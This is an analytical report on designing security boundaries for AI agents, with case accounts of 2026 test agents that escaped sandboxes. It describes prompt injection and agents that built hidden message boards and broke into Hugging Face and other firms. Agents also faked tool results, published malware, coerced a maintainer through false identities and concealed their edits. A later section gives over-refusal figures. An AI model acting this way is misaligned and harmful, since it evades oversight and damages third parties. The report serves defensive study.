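# Designing security and oversight when a model's capability ceiling and refusal behaviour are unknown

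## What is unknown about a model, and the security terms needed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell or a browser, that acts over many steps towards a task. While a chatbot only gives advice, an agent can also use the systems and spend the money it has been given access to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, its tools, outside data sources, a memory and some way of planning. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks for now.

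Securing an agent means deciding what it can access, which of its actions to record or review, and how to stop it. Engineers know roughly what ordinary software does when they make these decisions, but with an agent they usually don't know how much the model could do at its best or when it would refuse to do something harmful.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline a request or stop a task it judges harmful or unauthorised, is a propensity. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, just as a pharmacist who turns away a doubtful prescription still knows how to fill it.

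Capability and propensity have different mathematical forms in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the standard model of test scores, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's level, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with θ, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability therefore always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper gives each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and makes success proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), which rises and then falls as θ increases. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 at even odds and $500 at one chance in a hundred. The $30 option is worth most on average, but a timid chooser would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

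Refusal plausibly has the same hill shape. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator, an early browser agent, refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks in an internal test, and OpenAI had deliberately made it over-cautious. Four months later, OpenAI put a newer model behind what users saw as the same product, and its refusal behaviour changed. Refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100%, while the rate of needless refusals fell from 0.3 to 0.13.

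A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not have shown it, a gap that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes as competence without performance. Elicitation is the effort to close that gap through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. OpenAI tried a mild form of it on Operator. With ordinary prompts, the agent never managed to load a software image and launch a server, but with more detailed prompts it succeeded in 90% of attempts. On another task, finding a key stored on the computer, the extra help left the score at zero. That zero was partly a result of the set-up, since GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI had built Operator, scored 32% on the same task, and OpenAI attributed much of Operator's trouble to reading text from screenshots.

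Tests show at least what a model can do, but they leave open its capability ceiling, the most it could achieve with the best prompting, tools, training and computing budget. A model might also hold back during tests. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a model able to make every distinction its evaluator can make is able, in principle, to ignore the finer ones and answer as a weaker model would, although no model can fake a distinction it is unable to make. Behavioural tests therefore establish a minimum capability but not a maximum, unless the model cooperates. The proof does not address how often models conceal anything, or whether a particular model could work out how to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues similarly, without relying on the theorem, that passing a behavioural test shows only that the model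 did not act in a certain way on that occasion, not that it could not.

When a model's capability ceiling is unknown, designers choose an assumed capability level, the ability a design takes the model to have, and set it above what tests have shown. Bridge engineers similarly design for a heavier load than any lorry yet weighed on the site.

Knowing a model's exact capability ceiling would still not tell us what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested propensity separately from capability by giving agents simulated dangerous tools, so that choosing one took no dangerous skill. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job. The instructions explicitly warned against the harmful tool, the safe one kept returning errors, and the experimenters added pressure such as deadlines or shrinking resources. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool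 in 15.8% of cases, and in 59.3% when the experimenters gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warnings the same. Across the models tested, general capability had little to do with the result. Newer models may well do better, but such a large change from renaming a tool is a reason to distrust any single figure for a propensity.

A good refusal score does not limit capability either. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a developer can raise the score by optimising the refusal count, or by putting a filter in front of the model, without changing the model's underlying ability. The share of empty replies ranged from 0 to 78.6% across the twelve models in that evaluation, apparently because some providers filter silently. A tester who gets an empty reply may be measuring a filter that the next deployment will not have.

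Regulation has started to treat capabilities and propensities separately. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI providers requires them to examine both when they look for sources of risk.

### Three routes to the same harmful action

An agent that maintains a company's software could, for example, send the company's database password to an outside server. This harmful action can happen in three ways.

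A user can ask an agent to do something harmful. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an insider tells an update agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The model processes the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and enforces no boundary between them. For a coding agent, such a line could be in a source file or a package's documentation.

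The model can also cause harm while pursuing its task, without anyone asking it to. An agent told to make a failing test pass might copy the password to an online debugging service because that looks like the quickest fix. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that maximises a system's uptime by disabling security updates, which would force reboots. A model can also simply make mistakes. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, it made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or potentially severe, including an email to the wrong person. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents compromised the model-sharing platform Hugging Face with no outside attacker directing them.

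Researchers classify the routes differently. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) has a category for the user who means well and does not realise where a request leads, and *AgentDoG* (2026) lists faulty or malicious tools separately from other outside content. For someone building a boundary, these differences matter less than they seem to, because the outgoing request carries the same password to the same address whoever or whatever prompted it. A check on the destination and the data works without establishing why the request was made. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, therefore proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it, whether a prohibited action arises from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. The paper does not count an action as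 a violation if the system blocks it before it executes. Refusals, by contrast, are most likely to help when the request itself looks harmful, which is often true only of the first route.

Cause still matters afterwards. An insider, a poisoned document and a badly specified task call for different repairs.

### Walls, doors and guards

Most of the vocabulary for such boundaries is decades older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

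The wall and door are a security boundary, a line that only permitted actions or data can cross, whatever the component inside attempts. The screen at a bank counter is an example because it works equally well on honest and dishonest customers. The guard is the reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks each requested action against a policy and allows or blocks it. The American government's control catalogue, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

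The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. At the party, these are the doorman, the guest list, the locks and the walls, since the doorman is of little use if the list is wrong or the back window is open. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" here means that security fails if the part fails, so designers want as few trusted parts as possible, and the model is not one of them.

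Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs, just as a hotel key card opens one room, and only until checkout. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so their argument holds even if nobody is malicious.

Complete mediation requires every request that crosses the boundary to be checked, with no way around the check. Airports do this when they scan every passenger on every trip, including those they scanned the day before. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier answers, since permissions may have changed in between. People doubt the practicality of this principle more than any other. Smith (2012), reviewing their 1975 list, called complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and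 antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to be spread over several checkpoints, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. This is a coherent reply to Smith, but most of the difficulty lies in meeting those two conditions.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what code run by the model can access. Egress is network traffic leaving an environment, either directly or through another service. People often forget to check the indirect route.

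A system fails closed if it blocks or stops by default when a check, a monitor or a reviewer gives no answer. A turnstile that stays locked when its card reader loses power fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's related 1975 rule for missing permissions is to deny access unless something explicitly grants it. A mistake under this rule tends to lock out someone entitled to enter, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Blocking by default interrupts work and can sometimes do worse harm. Smith's example of the rule is a shop's back door that is locked against thieves but has a bar that opens it from inside in a fire.

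All of these terms concern prevention, which stops an action before it takes effect. Detection reveals that an action happened or was attempted, and response limits the consequences. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of detection on its own is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers, but the owner will see the damage and, if the papers were a battle plan, can respond by drawing up a new one. They doubted that this would carry over to computers, where a clever intruder can erase both the damage and the record of it. In 2012 Smith reported that logging had become essential to every secure system, but Saltzer and Schroeder's worry still applies to an agent that can write to its own log.

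### The coding agent and its parts

The company's coding agent reads a repository (the store of the company's source code), installs the packages the code depends on, runs the tests and proposes changes for a person to accept. The company starts 1,000 runs a day of 1,000 actions each, or a million actions a day. At 10 actions a minute, each run lasts an hour and forty minutes, so around 70 runs are in progress at any moment if they are spread evenly.

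At that volume, the deployed agent would encounter a situation that comes up once in 100,000 actions ten times a day, but a trial of 10,000 actions would probably miss it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that outside testing cannot settle whether a model is safe when the number of tests multiplied by the frequency of the triggering situation is about one or less.

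Following the division in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the line between untrusted and trusted parts runs as follows.

| Part | What it does | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each action | No |
| Agent program | Passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results | No |
| Repository text, packages, test output | Supply what the model reads | No |
| Shell and test runner | Execute commands inside the sandbox | No |
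| Sandbox and host operating system | Confine those commands | Yes |
| Policy | States which actions and data flows the company permits | Yes |
| Tool gateway and egress proxy | Check requests against the policy; together they are the reference monitor | Yes |
| Package mirror | Fetches approved packages from outside | Yes, though the packages are not |
| Credential store and log store | Hold passwords and records out of the agent's reach | Yes |
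| Merge control | Keeps a proposed change out of the main code until a person approves it | Yes |

The package mirror can reach the internet, and the agent can send it requests. Although it looks like a convenience, it therefore does part of the guard's job, and the company has to secure it accordingly.

In an ordinary action, the model requests a package, and the gateway checks whether this run may install packages and whether this one is on the approved list. If so, the mirror fetches the package and the sandbox receives the files, which the system still treats as untrusted. If the gateway finds no rule or does not respond, the package is not installed. If the model tries to send a file to an unknown address, the egress proxy blocks the transfer (prevention), the log store records the attempt (detection), and an operator or an automatic rule halts the run and replaces any password the model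 could have read (response).

A correct check can still enforce the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an open research problem to verify that a written policy captures what users and administrators intended. The coding agent's policy, for example, must allow it to propose changes, and the same permission covers harmful changes as well as useful ones.

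## How test agents reached real systems in 2026

In four cases between January and July 2026, AI agents in security tests got into real organisations' systems or tried to. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, were running their own tests. Anthropic and Google were using test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

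All of these agents had been told to attack something. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers wanted to measure the most the models could do, so in at least three cases they switched off the filters that block hacking in commercial versions. With the filters off, safety depended on containment and any restraint the models had learned in training.

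### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both ran without the usual filters and with a lighter system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) than OpenAI's products use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning a version without refusal training.

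The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal service, a copy of a product called Artifactory, that fetched packages from outside. The package mirror in the coding agent's design does the same job. Many runs shared one set of credentials for the service, which did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI was in effect assuming that only packages would pass through the service.

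The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open, and it tried to reach them by attacking the package service, but failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, turning the service into a message board. OpenAI had given them the credentials, so they could do this without hacking anything. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access.

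On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to get into the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the service and took it down late on 4 July.

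OpenAI then took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders were still unaware of the message board and its significance, although the responders of 27 June had seen it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public website. The repair had closed one flaw, but the agents then exploited another that nobody had known about. They had a new message board by that afternoon. Some of them had trained in the weeks when the old board was running.

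On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent extracted the credentials of one of Hugging Face's production servers, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

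OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was going on. Many of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were already attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. It has since conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

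METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. But of the 533 already established there when the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR found that they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

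The two reports differ on why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained them and were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check.

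METR's account also has weaknesses, which METR acknowledges. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although all the examples METR found were small trials.

### Tasks that no model had solved

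When OpenAI investigated why agents had gone to the message board, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in its internal evaluations. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may just be very hard. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the vulnerability the task specifies. This is more than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes get the flag by an unintended route.

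Time probably accounts for part of the effect. Agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more often, and an agent that cannot solve its task tends to use up its budget. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found earlier cases in which the research model was rewarded after getting round a broken or impossible task by unintended means, and the model probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of its training runs progressed.

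Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. The company's coding agent might have to repair a test that fails because an outside service has closed down, or install a package that its author has withdrawn. If one in a hundred of the company's 1,000 daily runs included such a task, ten agents a day would be in roughly the position of the ExploitGym agents, with a goal, a lot of time and no permitted way to reach the goal. They would not have instructions to attack anything, which should reduce the risk, but the agent of 8 May had no such instructions either and had been given a spreadsheet to fill in.

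### Anthropic and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. All three incidents involved Irregular's environments.

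The models had their normal safety training, but Anthropic had left off the filters and misuse monitoring that accompany its released models. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed. As a result, the machines had a live connection, and Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of any containment.

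In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, found a real company with the same name online and broke into it. It extracted credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

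The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most repeats, so the original stop may have been luck.

In Anthropic's first review, the AI agents searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further incident of similar severity.

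Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it took the targets to be part of a simulation. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now faults the models themselves for interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and for being reckless about possible harm. Both explanations have the same implication for someone designing the environment, because Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

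Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At Anthropic's rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of showing no incidents. The company with the coding agent starts 1,000 runs every day, so at the same rate it would have an incident about every three and a half weeks. Its real rate could be far lower, since its agent isn't instructed to attack.

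Irregular and Anthropic give somewhat different accounts of what happened. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, in which it invented a company name without realising that a real domain used it. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also thinks we can't learn anything about any particular model from the affair, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some stopped and others did not.

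### Gemini and the stop that came after entry

Models from other developers had used the same open connection. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident with OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), a model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the practice target's name.

Google's case became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed the details. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) summarises the reporting. In May, Irregular had asked Gemini models to retrieve information from an invented company in a test environment that should have been closed but was mistakenly connected to the internet. A real company had the same name. Gemini got into the systems of three companies, two with login details it found in public software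 repositories and the third by guessing passwords until one worked. It reportedly took no information, apparently because it had identified them as the wrong systems.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had not disclosed the incident earlier because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini did behave better than Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying its target as real. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems, and a security boundary is meant to prevent unauthorised logins, whether or not a theft follows. The company whose password Gemini guessed would have had good reason to treat the login as an attack.

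The public evidence for the stop is also limited. Kerns's account omits which Gemini versions were involved, how many runs there were, whether Google had switched off any filters, who first noticed the break-ins, and how long the models stayed inside before they stopped. It also mentions no published transcript or outside review. Both would be useful, because Anthropic's first explanation relied on what the model had written about itself, and closer study did not support it. Gemini may well have stopped for the reason Google gives, but nobody outside Google can yet check whether it would do so again.

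### AISI and internet access on purpose

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they would have the resources of a capable human attacker, including the ability to download tools. The agents were working on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges.

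In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events.

One test agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

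This activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was the quickest response of the four cases, but the agents had already been active for three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

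AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several instances and that this depended on people being alert. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's own systems. On the internet, AISI had been relying on the models' restraint. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that a model with alignment training needed this instruction. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for those earlier models, and it says that it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as capabilities grew.

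OpenAI's finding about impossible tasks explains some of what AISI saw. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. But agents also went outside that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as AISI intended.

AISI's rate was one run in 12, compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic looked for actual break-ins, and their tasks and mix of models also differed. Even so, a gap this wide is a reason not to apply a rate from one set-up to another.

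### Defeated boundaries and missing ones

Only OpenAI's agents defeated a boundary. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct attempts to reach the internet, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that the controls allowed them to use. Anthropic and Google were relying on a boundary that did not exist, while AISI knew that it had no boundary between its agents and the internet.

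Finding and exploiting a new flaw in widely used software takes considerable skill, so OpenAI's case is evidence that its models could do more than the design of the environment had allowed for. Claude, by contrast, used basic techniques against weakly protected systems, and the open connection took no skill to use.

The fixes also differ. OpenAI had to assume that any single control might fail, and it has since added layers of network control and isolation. Anthropic and Irregular could have found their problem beforehand by testing every path to the internet from inside the environment. AISI's configuration worked as intended, and the remedy was to reconsider whether the agents should have had open access.

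Important parts of the record are still missing even for the better-documented cases. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, so the account of the 27 June decision is OpenAI's own, and it does not include the on-call staff's reasons. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. When AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of a METR review.

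In the table, the time to stop runs from the first signal to the moment when staff began shutting the tests down.

| Case | Refusal condition | Boundary assumed | What failed | First signal | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Refusal training kept, filters off, lighter system prompt | Sandbox with no direct internet, packages through a shared service | Boundary defeated through unknown flaws in the package service | 26 May: staff saw forbidden internet access. 27 June: network-scan alert | 54 days from the May sighting and 22 from the June alert, with a pause in early July; 5½ hours from the 19 July alert |
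| Anthropic, from January | Safety training kept, filters off | Simulation with no internet | Boundary missing by mistake | 23 July: Anthropic's own transcript review | Same day, but about three months after the April incident and six after the January one |
| Gemini, May | Unclear | Closed test environment | Boundary missing by mistake | Unclear | Unclear; the models reportedly stopped themselves after gaining access |
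| AISI, July | Alignment training kept, filters off | Sandbox around AISI's own systems, the models' restraint towards the internet | Internet boundary missing by choice; restraint failed in 10 of 122 runs | 28 July: alert about data leaving through Tor | Within an hour, three days after the activity began |

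## Why refusals cannot serve as a security boundary

In at least three of the four cases of 2026, agents attacked real people or organisations even though the developers had kept the models' refusal training. Those were tests with the filters off and with instructions to attack something, so a model in an ordinary product probably behaves better, and OpenAI has evidence that it does, by a large factor. But refusals only make incidents rarer, and a designer also has to know how bad the worst incident could be.

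### A learned probability

Developers teach refusal through examples and feedback, which make a model more likely to decline requests like those it saw in training. But no code in the model forbids it from sending out a password. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because a model's output is partly random.

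They compare this to the NX bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running the contents of a region of memory as a program. Memory protection relies on that setting working every time, and would be worth little if it worked only most of the time. Similarly, a monitor that correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find.

Ordinary security boundaries fail too, and OpenAI's agents got past one through flaws in a package service. But an engineer can find a software flaw, repair it and check the repair against a written rule, even if other flaws turn up later. The model contains no such rule for refusals, and further training changes the odds of refusal for many requests at once, including some that nobody meant to affect. Christodorescu and colleagues think building provable defences on such a component may be impossible.

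### Context the model cannot check

*A Content-Based Framework* is one attempt to make refusal decisions less arbitrary.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security weaknesses. The code's owner might send it as a routine check, and a thief might send the same words as the first step of a break-in. The two cases differ in whether the sender has permission, which can't be determined from the text.

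A model cannot dependably check a sender's claim to have permission, because even if it asks for documents, a forged one may look just like a real one. Models also differ in how they react to such claims. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that 2024 models refused 21.8% of legitimate requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Neither reaction depends on whether the claim is true. The company that runs the coding agent can check permission more reliably, because its own records show who has logged in and what that person may do.

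Prompt injection is a related problem, and David C explains why it is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older flaw that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token, a fragment of text, from all the text before it. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but David C expects that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

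David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a high-privilege component that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if the model will always be confusable, the designer has to assume that an attacker who can write something the agent reads may be able to use every tool the agent has. For the coding agent, that attacker could be anyone who contributes to the documentation of a package it installs. David C therefore recommends enforcing fixed limits on the system from outside the model, and adds that a language model may not suit a task if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

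Resistance to injection has improved a lot since David C wrote this in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks the model withstood in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%. This progress is consistent with David C's argument, which is about whether the failure rate can reach zero.

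### Two studies of security agents

Two studies from 2026 measured refusal in agents doing security work. One looked at tasks the researchers thought an agent should refuse, and the other at tasks where refusing would have been a mistake.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 29 challenges involving weaknesses in websites. All the challenges came from government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, where the researchers propose that agents should always refuse offensive work. The easiest challenges used bare dummy pages. The middle level placed the researchers' own flawed pages inside what looked to the agent like a real organisation's website. At the hardest level, the agent had to plan a security assessment of a real site without attacking it.

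At the middle level, each model attempted 20 challenges five times. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%, while the other six models refused at most 5% of the time. Agents examined the target first and then refused, as the researchers had hoped, in only 18 of the 800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, although it had refused every dummy-page task when the pages appeared under a real site's address, which was in effect the reverse of what it should have done. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request and hardly at all on the agent's environment.

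At the hardest level, six of the eight models never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because planning an assessment is milder than carrying out an attack, and Jones and colleagues attribute the low rates largely to that. More worryingly, when asked to judge the target after a first look, the models identified it as a real, live system in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. A defensive purpose appeared in 69% of the reasons they later gave for going ahead, although the instructions had not mentioned one. Newer models may score better, and there is no agreed standard for what an agent should refuse, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. But the models did not reliably refuse when they recognised a real target, and the same thing happened with some of Anthropic's agents in the 2026 incidents.

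*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with versions that third parties had modified to refuse less. The models were two sizes of Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempted 30 authorised security tasks in a sandbox, such as finding a planted flaw, checking that a repair worked or writing a report. The researchers recorded 1,500 security runs, and 800 runs on ordinary coding tasks for comparison.

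| Model | Success, original version | Success, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The Gemma figures are not proof that refusal training was holding the original models back, because neither version of the larger Gemma refused anything in any run. The original version read the right files but often failed to name the flaw correctly. The altered Gemma models also did much better on ordinary coding, so their advantage wasn't specific to security. The altered Llama did worse than the original mainly because it struggled to use its tools in 124 of its 150 runs.

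The two larger Gemma models refused equally often, but one succeeded about twenty times as often as the other. An evaluator who counted only successes could mistake the original's failures for restraint. The altered versions may differ from the originals in more than refusal, so the study can't isolate the effect of refusal training, but it shows that a refusal rate is a poor guide to what an agent will achieve. David and Gervais recommend measuring refusals, unsafe actions, tool failures and the quality of evidence separately.

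### Refusing legitimate work

A company that chooses the model that refuses most might also have more of its legitimate requests refused. Campbell and colleagues tested models on 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B together refused 12.2% of them, with Claude refusing most often (19.5%) and Llama least (6.6%).

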